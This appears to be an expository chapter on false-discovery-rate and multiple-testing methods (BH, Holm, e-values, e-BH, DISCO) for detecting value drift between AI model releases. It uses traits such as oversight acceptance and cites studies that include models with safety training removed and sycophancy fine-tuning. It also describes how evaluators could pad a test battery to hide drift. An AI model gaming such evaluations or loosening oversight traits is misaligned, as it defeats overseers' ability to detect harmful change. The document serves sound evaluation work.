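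The basic proofs for these methods require independent p-values. Zrnic and colleagues give a version of Batch-BH that allows positive dependence within a release but still requires independence between releases. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the proofs for LORD and SAFFRON to positive dependence between nearby tests. Reusing one baseline all year makes p-values dependent even across distant releases, which neither extension covers. It also allows the same lasting drift to be flagged at every release. Each flag brings a reward that makes a false flag on another trait more likely, even though the evaluator learns nothing new from the repeated flags.

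### Evidence that multiplies

A p-value is valid only if the evaluator decides beforehand when to stop collecting data. An evaluator who checks it after every batch of questions and stops when it falls below 0.05 will falsely flag drift more than 5% of the time. E-values, the measures of evidence behind closed BH and closed BY, allow repeated checks.

An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It can be interpreted as the payout from a fair bet of one unit of money against the null hypothesis. A bettor can't expect to profit if the null hypothesis is true, so a large payout is evidence of drift. The chance of an e-value of 20 or more is then at most 1/20, so rejecting the null hypothesis at 20 or more gives a test at the 5% threshold.

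Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a fall in oversight acceptance and considers only questions where exactly one version gives the aligned answer. If the update changed nothing, that version is equally likely to be the old or the new one. The evaluator multiplies the running total by 1.5 each time the old version gives the aligned answer and by 0.5 each time the new one does. These factors average one, so the bet is fair. After ten such questions, nine of them pointing to a fall, the e-value is 1.5⁹ × 0.5, or 19.2. Another question pointing to a fall would raise it above 20.

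Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that the product of independent e-values is an e-value. This also holds when each new e-value has an expected value of at most one given the earlier results. Three releases with e-values of 5 each combine to 125. If the evaluator reuses the baseline answers, an unlucky baseline skews every comparison in the same direction, and the product is no longer valid. The average is valid however the e-values depend on each other, but in this example it is only 5.

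A running product of e-values tests whether a trait has been stable at every release so far, so a large value does not show when the trait changed. Long stability also makes later drift harder to detect, because losing bets may have reduced the total from 1 to 0.1 by the time the trait changes. An evaluator can prevent this by dividing the initial money equally among twelve bets, one starting at each of twelve releases. The total is still an e-value, and it is at least one twelfth of what the evaluator would have by starting the whole bet at the right release.

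Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use this approach to compare a baseline model with an updated one. Both models answer each new prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier batches, bets on how the two scores will differ. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the updated model's, the running total is multiplied by

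(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

The tolerance ε lets the evaluator ignore small changes. When ε is zero and the scores have the same distribution, the factor averages one. The test reports a change if the total reaches 20, and the chance that this ever happens without a real change is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and larger changes needed fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They repeated that check only 24 times, which is too few to verify the rate, but the mathematical proof of the 5% limit doesn't depend on the experiment. Their test covers one behaviour at a time, so testing forty behaviours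 still requires a correction for multiple tests.

### The price of allowing any dependence

Wang and Ramdas (2020) adapt BH to e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(kα), and flags the k traits with the largest e-values. With forty traits and a 5% target, flagging one trait requires an e-value of at least 800, flagging five requires at least 160 each, and flagging all forty requires at least 20 each.

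The proof is shorter than the one for BH. If e-BH raises R flags, each flagged trait has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αeᵢ/m. Each unchanged trait therefore adds at most αeᵢ/m to the false share, and the expected value of eᵢ is at most one. Adding up the m₀ unchanged traits gives

FDR ≤ αm₀/m ≤ α.

e-BH works however the e-values depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) makes the same argument and notes that the e-values needn't be individually valid, as long as the expected values for the unchanged traits add up to no more than the number of tests.

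An evaluator who has only p-values can convert them to e-values. Vovk and Wang give the rule e = κp^(κ−1) for any κ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. With κ = 1/2 this is 1/(2√p), so the smallest p-value in the forty-trait example, 0.0002, becomes about 35. That is far below 800, and e-BH flags nothing. A trait would need a p-value of about 0.0000004 to reach 800 with this κ. Even the best κ for 0.0002, chosen after seeing that p-value, would give only 216.

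Part of the loss comes from converting p-values to e-values, which can discard evidence. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), a similar rule turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 0.11. E-values calculated directly from the data can be larger. The Bayes factors in the previous section are e-values if the test statistics are normal and the evaluator chose the assumed drift of 2.8 standard errors beforehand. The largest is 331, but e-BH still flags nothing when applied to them.

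| Method | Valid under any dependence? | Flags at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| BH | No | 7 |
| Holm | Yes | 3 |
| BY | Yes | 1 |
| e-BH with converted p-values | Yes | 0 |
| e-BH with Bayes factors | Yes | 0 |

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) observes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often much lower than its target, which reduces its power. Closed testing recovers some of that power. *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example with e-values of 60, 39 and 11. At a 5% target, the e-BH thresholds are 60, 30 and 20, so e-BH flags the first two, whereas closed e-BH flags all three. But at that target, closed e-BH cannot flag anything unless the average e-value in the battery is at least 20. In the forty-trait example, the Bayes factors average about 16, so it flags nothing. At a 10% target, the required average is 10, and closed e-BH flags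 the strongest stance trait.

For one battery with a fixed number of questions, Holm is therefore a better choice than e-BH. E-values are useful when an evaluator can keep asking questions. In the earlier bet, suppose 80% of the disagreements between versions point to a fall. With the best factors, 1.6 and 0.4, the e-value reaches 20 after about 16 disagreements and 800 after about 35. Correcting for forty traits therefore roughly doubles the data needed.

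### Patterns that an AI agent proposes

A fixed battery of tests cannot detect a change outside the traits it covers. To find such changes, an evaluator can ask an AI agent to question the model and report any patterns it finds. But the agent may consider many patterns and report only the most striking, often using as evidence the same answers that suggested them.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reports are wrong. Agents in this Google DeepMind study looked for patterns in a text or image model. One task was to find dishes whose recipes were longer in French than in English, and another was to find prompts that produced answers without hedging words. Three image tasks covered the colours of cats, whether people were right-handed, and the accuracy of mirror images. There was no list of correct answers,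 so Madras and colleagues retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the resulting p-values.

The estimated false discovery rate (FDR) was roughly 40% to 95% for five methods that relied on the agent's judgement. Asking the model to describe its own behaviour was the least reliable method on the text tasks, with an FDR of 93%. An agent that chose its own queries and kept a research log did best on those tasks, with an FDR of 27%, but its FDR on the image tasks was 53%.

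Testing the reports on new data removes most of these errors. Madras and colleagues gave the agent half the queries to find patterns, used the other half to test them, and then applied e-BH. This brought the FDR close to the 10% target on average, although it stayed above the target for some methods on the image tasks. For the same total number of queries, true discoveries fell by 36% on average. An evaluator who fixes the list of patterns before collecting the new data could also use BH or Holm.

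Dividing the queries in advance is wasteful if some patterns need only a few and others need many. An agent could decide as it goes, but standard e-BH needs a limit on the number of hypotheses from the start. If the agent stopped proposing hypotheses as soon as one e-value looked large, it would test few hypotheses when chance had produced a large e-value. The threshold would then be lowest when a false flag was most likely. Setting a generous limit avoids this, but if the agent is allowed thirty hypotheses and tests only fifteen, the threshold is twice what it would be with a limit of fifteen.

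DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, lets the evaluator use the actual number tested:

1. The agent selects a new hypothesis or one it has already tested.
2. It sends the model a batch of new queries and calculates a p-value.
3. It converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into that hypothesis's running total.
4. It freezes the hypothesis once the total reaches a set maximum or after a set number of rounds.
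5. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH to all the hypotheses tested, with an adjusted target.

The proof makes four assumptions. The freezing rules must be fixed in advance. When choosing what to test next, the agent may see only a broad range for each total, such as "below 50", and not the model's answers. The p-values of true null hypotheses must have a known distribution. The model must be static, meaning each answer depends only on its query.

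With two ranges, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × E + K × P,

where K is the most hypotheses the agent could test, P is the chance that a true null hypothesis reaches the maximum, and E is the largest expected total for one that hasn't. In one setting, with a 5% target, at most thirty hypotheses and a maximum of 200, P is 0.00006 and E is 1, so the bound is 5.2%. With a maximum of 50 and a more aggressive conversion rule, it is 12%, and the evaluator has to lower the target used in the last step.

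The main experiments compared DISCO with a similar method that fixes the maximum number of hypotheses in advance.

| Method | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| DISCO | 7.11 | 6.92 |
| No correction, flag at an e-value of 10 | 7.86 | 5.92 |

DISCO made over 60% more discoveries than the fixed-maximum method, though almost no more on the mirror-image task. The estimated FDR was about 1% or less for all three methods, including the one without a correction, so these tasks hardly tested error control. In a separate simulation where real patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded its FDR target, but DISCO did not. The experiments used a version of the guarantee calculated after each run. Madras and colleagues expect this version to hold about 97% of the time.

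### Adapting DISCO to value drift

Rare patterns are more relevant to value drift, since most updates probably leave most values nearly unchanged. DISCO's tasks also concerned a single model, and many involved easily checked features, such as word counts. A drift hypothesis compares two versions, for example "when a user claims to be the developer, the new version accepts correction less often than the old one". Judging acceptance usually requires a scoring model, and an agent would report that model's biases as readily as real drift.

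A drift version would send each new prompt to both versions and test the paired differences. It could not reuse baseline answers, and both versions would have to stay fixed during the search, which an outside evaluator can't guarantee for a model on a company's server. Sign-flip p-values from small batches take only a few values, so the evaluator would have to randomize them slightly to give them the known distribution that DISCO requires. Richter and colleagues' test already compares two versions, but its bets change as the network learns, so the distribution of its e-values is unknown and the test would fit the fixed-maximum method better.

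The freezing rule would need to change too. With a 10% target and thirty hypotheses, ordinary e-BH requires an e-value of 300 to flag a single hypothesis, but in the main experiments DISCO stopped testing a hypothesis once its accumulated e-value reached 50. That works when an agent finds several strong patterns, because they lower the threshold for each other. If only one value had changed, DISCO could easily stop collecting evidence before it had enough to report the change.

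Hiding the answers from the agent also makes it harder to refine a vague idea. An evaluator could first let the agent read a separate set of answers, then use DISCO only for the resulting hypotheses. Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts used to find it. The evaluator should therefore test a pattern on questions from a different source before adding it to the battery as a new trait.

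## What counts as one family of tests

Every correction depends on the family, which is the set of tests that its error rate covers, so adding a trait to a battery can change the verdict on traits already in it. In most examples so far, the family has been the forty traits of one battery, tested once.

Real evaluations offer more choices. Suppose an evaluator tests forty traits in three models and five languages, with two wordings of the prompt and two scoring models. That makes 2,400 tests per release, or 28,800 over twelve monthly releases. If nothing changed all year, uncorrected tests at the 5% threshold would produce 1,440 false flags on average. A Bonferroni correction over the whole year would require p-values below 0.0000017 and would miss nearly every real drift.

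Using two prompt wordings or two scoring models need not add tests. They usually measure the same drift, so the evaluator can average their scores and run one test. Testing all four combinations separately and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false alarm rate. If the four results were independent, an unchanged trait would have an 18.5% chance of being flagged instead of 5%. Real results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Languages and tested models often do add tests, because a report often makes separate claims about them, such as "the new version accepts correction less often in Korean".

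A practical rule is to put two tests in the same family if either could trigger the same decision or support the same statement in the report. No formula identifies the right family, because an error rate can be defined for any set of tests.

### The same p-values in different families

The table shows the results of applying BH and Holm at 5% to the forty-trait example, with the tests grouped in five ways. It includes only flags on the original forty traits.

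| Grouping | BH flags | BH flags on oversight | Holm flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of forty | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Ten safety-critical traits and thirty others | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Eight families, one per group | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Forty traits plus sixty stable ones | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Forty traits plus twenty certain to drift | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Testing the safety-critical traits separately doubles the oversight flags. In a family of ten, the fourth BH threshold is 0.02, so the oversight trait with a p-value of 0.0195 passes. The one at 0.016 is then flagged too, because BH flags every trait with a smaller p-value than one that passes. In the family of forty, these two traits ranked eighth (0.016) and ninth (0.0195), and both missed their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.01125. The other thirty traits still produce the same five flags.

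The extra flags come with a higher risk of false alarms. If nothing has drifted, each of two independent families has a 5% chance of a false flag, so the chance of at least one is 9.75%. With eight families it is 34%. The false share of the combined list can't exceed the sum of the false shares of the separate lists, so two families with an FDR of 5% each have a combined FDR of at most 10%.

An evaluator who has seen the results can use this freedom to get more flags or fewer. For example, counting tradition and achievement as safety-critical would enlarge the safety family from ten traits to twenty. Neither group contains a small p-value, so BH would flag one oversight trait instead of four. The change might even look cautious, because it treats more traits as safety-critical.

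Adding stable traits has a similar effect. Adding 60, for a total of 100, lowers every BH threshold by 60%, and only three stance traits still pass. Even a few additions would change the results, because several of the originally flagged traits barely passed. Two extra stable traits would remove the second oversight flag, three would cut the total number of flags from seven to four, and 44 would remove the last oversight flag. A developer who wanted a reassuring report could pad the battery with questions that every version answers the same way.

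The stricter threshold is appropriate when an evaluator wants to know about all 100 traits, because testing more traits creates more chances to find a small p-value by luck. But the evidence about oversight is the same in both batteries, and if a decision depends only on the five oversight traits, there is no reason to correct for the other 95.

Traits that are certain to drift loosen the thresholds instead. Suppose an update is meant to change the model's style, and the evaluator adds twenty traits such as answer length and use of bullet points, all with p-values near zero. These take the first twenty ranks, so the original trait with the ninth-smallest p-value now ranks 29th out of 60. Its threshold is 29 × 0.05/60 = 0.024, so its p-value of 0.0195 passes, as it would have with only eleven added traits.

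The FDR is still at most 5% over all 29 flags, but twenty of those flags can't be false. At a cutoff of 0.0195, forty unchanged traits would produce 0.78 false flags on average. That is less than 3% of all 29 flags but nearly 9% of the other nine, which are the only ones anyone would investigate. If none of the original forty traits had changed and the tests were independent, adding the style traits would raise the chance of at least one false flag among those forty from 5% to about 51%.

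Holm can't be manipulated this way. Once it has flagged the twenty style traits, it tests the remaining forty at the same thresholds it would have used without the style traits. Adding stable traits affects Holm as much as BH, and splitting the battery into small families affects it more.

### Whether to adjust at all

Some researchers avoid having to choose a family by rejecting corrections. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that making no adjustments leads to fewer errors of interpretation. Corrections treat chance as the default explanation for everything a researcher observes, which Rothman thought contradicts the premise of empirical science that nature follows regular laws. He also thought that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings.

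This argument has some force for value batteries. Few traits stay exactly the same after an update, and in the earlier power example Bonferroni missed more than half of the drifts that uncorrected tests would find. Leaving the p-values uncorrected does little harm if the evaluator reports every estimate with its interval and a flag only leads someone to read more answers.

Rothman's policy is harder to justify when flags lead to action. When an evaluator retests the same weights on a new server, every flag is due to chance, and uncorrected tests of forty traits would still raise at least one false alarm about 87% of the time. The policy also relies on readers seeing all the results. If a report or news story mentions only the most striking drift, its readers can't adjust for selection themselves.

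The psychologist Mark Rubin takes a narrower position, which depends on the claim that the tests support. He distinguishes three kinds of claim:

- **At least one of these traits has drifted.** Any one significant result is enough, so each additional test adds another chance of error. Rubin accepts a correction here.
- **All of these traits have drifted.** Every result has to be significant, so additional tests make a false claim less likely, and no correction is needed.
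- **This particular trait has drifted.** Only that trait's own test matters. Its false alarm rate is 5% whether the evaluator tests one trait or forty, so Rubin sees no reason to correct it.

Under Rubin's distinction, a rule such as "delay the release if any safety trait drifts" needs a correction because it relies on the first kind of claim, even if the report then names the trait. The distinction also supports testing without a correction when an evaluator planned from the start to examine one trait, perhaps because the new training data concerned it, and would have reported the result either way.

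The difficult case is an evaluator who runs forty tests and writes a paragraph about each significant one. Each paragraph concerns a particular trait, so Rubin would not correct any of the tests for multiple comparisons. But the evaluator would have written a similar paragraph about any other trait that reached significance, and if the update changed nothing, every such paragraph would be wrong. Each test does have a 5% error rate, as Rubin says, but that is how often unchanged traits get flagged. Readers want to know how many of the flagged traits are unchanged. The FDR is the expected share of flagged traits that are unchanged, so it can matter even to an evaluator who never claims that "at least one" trait changed.

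Efron accepts that some adjustment is needed but warns against combining different classes of tests without thought. In a 2008 paper on when to combine tests, he showed that analyzing them together can be too strict for one class and too lenient for another. One of his examples compares brain scans of dyslexic and non-dyslexic children, in which the front and back halves of the brain show different patterns of results.

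His argument takes one formula. Let fdr(z) be the probability that a trait with test statistic z is unchanged, calculated from all the traits together. For traits in a class A, the probability is

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × P₀(A | z) / P(A | z),

where P(A | z) is the probability that a trait with that statistic belongs to class A, and P₀(A | z) is the same probability among unchanged traits only. If class A contains more than its share of the real drifts, the ratio is below one, and the combined analysis is too strict for it.

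The oversight trait with a p-value of 0.0085, which had a Bayes factor of 16 in the earlier calculation, shows how much this can matter. If a quarter of all traits have drifted, there is a 16% chance that this trait is unchanged. If half of the safety-critical traits have drifted, the chance is 6%, and if only one in ten of them has, it is 36%.

Efron's warning is a good reason to analyse style traits and safety traits separately, because an evaluator knows before testing that they behave differently. But it doesn't justify dividing traits into ever smaller classes. Ten traits are too few to show how common drift is within a class, so the evaluator would need data from earlier releases to estimate it. Small classes also lose the averaging that makes separate analyses safe when each class contains thousands of tests.

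The economists Davide Viviano, Kaspar Wüthrich and Paul Niehaus argue that the correction should depend on the cost of research. In their model, a researcher benefits from positive findings and decides whether a study is worth its cost. A regulator sets the thresholds, partly to discourage studies of treatments that don't work. If testing more treatments costs nothing extra, a researcher could profit by testing many and waiting for a lucky result, so the threshold for each test should fall as the number of tests rises, as it does with the Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of tests, the expense already deters this and the thresholds need no adjustment.

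In the simplest version, each test's threshold is proportional to the average cost per test. The table shows the thresholds for forty traits, assuming a study of one trait would use a 5% threshold.

| Cost of each extra trait, relative to the first | Threshold per trait |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| Half | 2.6% |
| A tenth | 0.61% |
| Nothing | 0.125% |

Adding traits to an automated battery costs little, which favours thresholds near the bottom of the table. Viviano and colleagues also used data on the costs of drug trials and found that some adjustment is warranted for those trials, but that standard corrections may be too strict.

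Two features of Viviano and colleagues' model fit drift testing poorly. It assumes that researchers want positive findings, whereas a developer testing its own AI before release may prefer to find nothing. That developer benefits from a stricter threshold and can get one by adding easily measured traits to a single family. The model also treats several outcomes of one treatment differently from several treatments, and forty traits measured after one update are closer to several outcomes. If one decision depends on all the outcomes, they recommend combining them into an index. But an average can hide a large fall in a single safety trait, as Kaplan's overall score did, so an index would need to weight safety traits heavily.

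### Claiming that no value drifted

Developers may prefer to report that an update left a model's values unchanged, but an absence of flags can't support that claim. If one trait has drifted by an amount that Bonferroni detects a third of the time, the report will miss that drift two thirds of the time. Stricter corrections make such reassurance easier to obtain because they produce fewer flags.

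The evaluator has to test for stability directly. A trait passes an equivalence test at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for its drift lies entirely within a margin set in advance. "No value drifted" then means that every trait is within its margin, which is Rubin's second kind of claim. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests. If it is false, at least one trait has drifted beyond its margin. The evaluator can make the claim only if every trait passes, and that trait has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many others the battery contains.

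The drawback of requiring all forty traits to pass is low power. If every trait is stable, each has a 90% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, all forty pass only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). An evaluator would then almost never confirm that a stable model is stable. Positive correlation between traits would raise the chance that all forty pass, up to 90% if they all passed or failed together.

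For an 80% chance that all forty traits pass, each trait needs a 99.4% chance of passing. If the true shifts are exactly zero, this takes about 1.8 times as many questions per trait as 90% power does. If every true shift is a fifth of the margin, it takes about 2.5 times as many as 90% power at zero shift. With a margin of 5 points and true shifts of zero, each trait's standard error would need to be about 1.1 points. Kaplan's most precise comparison, self-interest in Qwen with reasoning on, was about that precise. The Llama comparison on the same trait would have needed nearly twelve times as many questions to reach that precision.

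An evaluator can also derive the margin from the data by calculating an equivalence bound for each trait, as Kaplan did. The largest of the forty bounds supports a claim such as "no trait moved by more than 12 points". This claim has at most a 5% chance of being false, because it can be false only if the trait that moved most moved further than its own bound. This method also needs no correction, but the largest bound may be disappointingly wide. With standard errors of 3 points and no real drift, a single trait's bound is typically about 7 points, and the largest of forty is about 12.

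Equivalence tests reverse the incentive to pad the battery with extra traits, because each added trait is another one that could fail. But they also give researchers a reason to drop noisy traits or widen their margins after seeing the results.

### Three published choices

Researchers who test language models have defined families of tests in different ways. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treated all the tests in their paper as one family. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answers to suit what a user seems to believe. They sampled 64 answers to each question and rewarded those that were more common than the model's own responses had predicted. They made 26 training runs with five small models and compared each model before and after training. Among other things, they measured accuracy on true/false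 questions, how often a user's opinion changed the answer, and how long the model held its position through five turns of argument.

BH at 5% over all 166 tests left 77 significant, with p-values up to 0.0228. Mytsyk and colleagues treated all the tests as one family because they regard the FDR as "a property of the entire set of comparisons the paper reports". But an FDR can equally be defined for one experiment or one model. They printed every uncorrected p-value, so readers can apply BH to other families.

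| Family | Significant tests | Llama's two multi-turn improvements | Phi-3's fall in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 tests | 77 | Significant | Significant |
| One per experiment (4 families) | 76 | Significant | Not significant |
| One per base model (5) | 76 | Not significant | Significant |
| One per table of results (42) | 82 | Not significant | Significant |
| No correction, 5% threshold | 86 | Significant | Significant |

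The total is nearly the same in the first three rows, but two of the paper's claims change. Mytsyk and colleagues report that all five base models improved significantly on at least two of seven multi-turn measures. For Llama, those two measures have p-values of 0.0154 and 0.0155. If Llama's thirteen tests are treated as one family, the fourth threshold is just under 0.0154, so both measures narrowly miss significance and only one of the model's four significant results remains. The two measures are closely related, since one records when the model first gave way in a set of conversations and the other records how often it switched sides in the same conversations.

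The other claim concerns the true/false questions. Phi-3 was the only model besides SmolLM3, the main test model, whose sycophancy fell significantly on them, and only with the prompt used in training. That result (p = 0.0202) would not be significant after correction in a family limited to the comparison between models. Only SmolLM3 would then provide evidence that the method reduces this measure of sycophancy.

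SmolLM3 accounts for 58 of the 77 significant results. Many of these come from variants of the same method applied to the same starting model, so they repeat much the same finding. They loosen the threshold for Llama and Phi-3, just as style traits loosened it for oversight. Treating each model's tests as a separate family works better for a claim about whether one particular model improved.

The direction of the tests matters more than the choice of family in this study. Mytsyk and colleagues tested only for improvement, so no deterioration could be significant. If each test covered both directions, BH over all 166 tests would leave 69 significant results, 64 improvements and five deteriorations. One variant of the reward raised the share of answers that changed under a user's influence from 23% to 47%. Neither Llama's multi-turn improvements nor Phi-3's fall in sycophancy would remain significant.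 A drift test should normally cover both directions, since an evaluator needs to know about changes for the worse.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, treated each model's 100 tests as one family. They tested whether models' preferences fit together, using 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. Sixteen model configurations chose between every version and each of thirty fixed statements. For each model and ladder, they tested whether a version's position helped predict the model's choices, then applied BH to each model's p-values. The share of significant ladders ranged from 85% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 99% for GLM-4.5 Base, and was 95.1% across all models.

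This family matches the claims, which are about individual models, but pooling all 1,600 tests would have made little difference. With 85 significant results out of 100, the BH threshold for Opus is 0.0425, compared with about 0.048 in the pooled family. The p-values come from 200 shuffles, so they vary in steps of 0.005, and only Opus ladders with a p-value of 0.045 would become significant. There can be at most four of those, because if there were five, they would already be significant under BH without pooling.

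When nearly every null hypothesis is false, BH is hardly stricter than an uncorrected 5% threshold. The choice of family would have mattered much more if few of the effects had been real. The smallest valid p-value from 200 shuffles is 1/201, which is above the first nine BH thresholds in a family of 100. With valid p-values, BH would therefore flag either no ladders or at least ten.

The test was also easy to pass because its null hypothesis was that position carries no information. Rejecting that hypothesis gives little evidence about whether a model's values are coherent. GLM-4.5 Base had the highest share of significant ladders, yet its preference for a statement rose or stayed level at every step in only 10.1% of comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues rely mainly on this stricter measure to judge coherence.

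They also ran an uncorrected trend test on each of the 48,000 combinations of model, ladder and fixed statement, and found a significant trend in 77.2%. They report only this overall share, which readers can compare with the 5% expected by chance, so the tests need no correction unless someone uses them to identify which combinations have a real trend.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, treated each table of results as one family of tests. They placed short passages, such as a description of a pleasant breakfast or of a foul-smelling stranger, before moral dilemmas and measured how the model's choice changed. One table contains 40 tests comparing choices after a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant passage, or no passage, in four models, for clear-cut and ambiguous dilemmas. After Holm's correction within the table, 14 tests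 are significant.

Shaw and colleagues print only the corrected p-values, but most of the original ones can be recovered. In a family of forty tests, Holm multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next by 39, and so on. The fifteenth smallest corrected value is 0.0792, so dividing it by 26 gives the original value, 0.0030. Where several tests share a corrected value, their original values lie within a known range. Where the corrected value is capped at 1, the original has only a known lower limit. These values and limits are enough to apply Holm to other families.

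| Family for Holm's correction | Significant tests out of forty |
|---|---|
| Combined with 24 related tests from another table | 12 |
| The table by itself | 14 |
| Clear-cut and ambiguous dilemmas separately | 15 |
| Each model separately | 17 |
| No correction | 25 |

With a separate family for each model, Gemma has one significant result instead of none, a difference between pleasant and unpleasant passages in clear-cut dilemmas. With the larger family, Llama loses two significant results. One is that unpleasant passages lead to fewer moral choices than neutral ones in clear-cut dilemmas. This result is significant for two of the four models in the original table, but for only one with the larger family.

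The 24 related tests check whether the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is greater than zero. Almost any change to a prompt shifts a model's probabilities slightly, so 22 of them are significant. Those results provide little information about morality. If Shaw and colleagues had used BH, adding such tests to the family would have loosened the thresholds for the directional tests.

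The largest effect doesn't depend on any of these choices. In clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant passages reduced Llama's probability of choosing the moral action from 96% to 66%, with a corrected p-value below 10⁻⁴⁸.

### What to fix in advance and disclose

An evaluator can prevent most manipulation of the family by writing down a few decisions before seeing the results:

- the list of traits, and the rule for dropping any of them
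- each claim or decision that the report will support, with its family and error rate
- how to combine languages, prompt wordings and scoring models
- whether each test covers one direction or both
- the margin for any claim that a trait is stable

Safety-critical traits should often have their own family, because they inform separate decisions. The plan should then state the error rate for the whole report. Using two families, each with a 5% error rate, is easy to defend, but using forty is the same as making no correction. Style traits and any others the update was meant to change should go in a separate family or be reported in a plain description of the update.

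The report should list every test the evaluator ran, including those on stable and discarded traits, and any departure from the plan. For each trait, it should give the estimated drift, its standard error and the uncorrected p-value, so that a reader with a different decision to make can choose a different family. The p-values should have enough digits for the reader to apply another correction. Mytsyk and colleagues report four decimal places, which is enough for BH but not for Holm across all 166 tests. Under Holm, one p-value printed as 0.0004 would be compared with a threshold of 0.00038, and the reader couldn't tell whether the unrounded value passed.

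The evaluator also needs a rule for adding traits to the battery. In the forty-trait example, the oversight trait with a p-value of 0.0085 would lose its flag if the evaluator added two stable traits before the next release, even if the model's behaviour and the evidence were the same. The evaluator can keep the original traits as a fixed family and test new ones separately, at least until the next planned revision of the battery.

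It also helps to report which traits are still flagged when the tests are grouped into other reasonable families. In the forty-trait example, BH flags the three strongest stance traits in all five groupings, the two strongest oversight traits in four, and the next two oversight traits in three. Only flags from the planned family should count, because an evaluator who chose a grouping afterwards could report as few as zero or as many as four drifted oversight traits.
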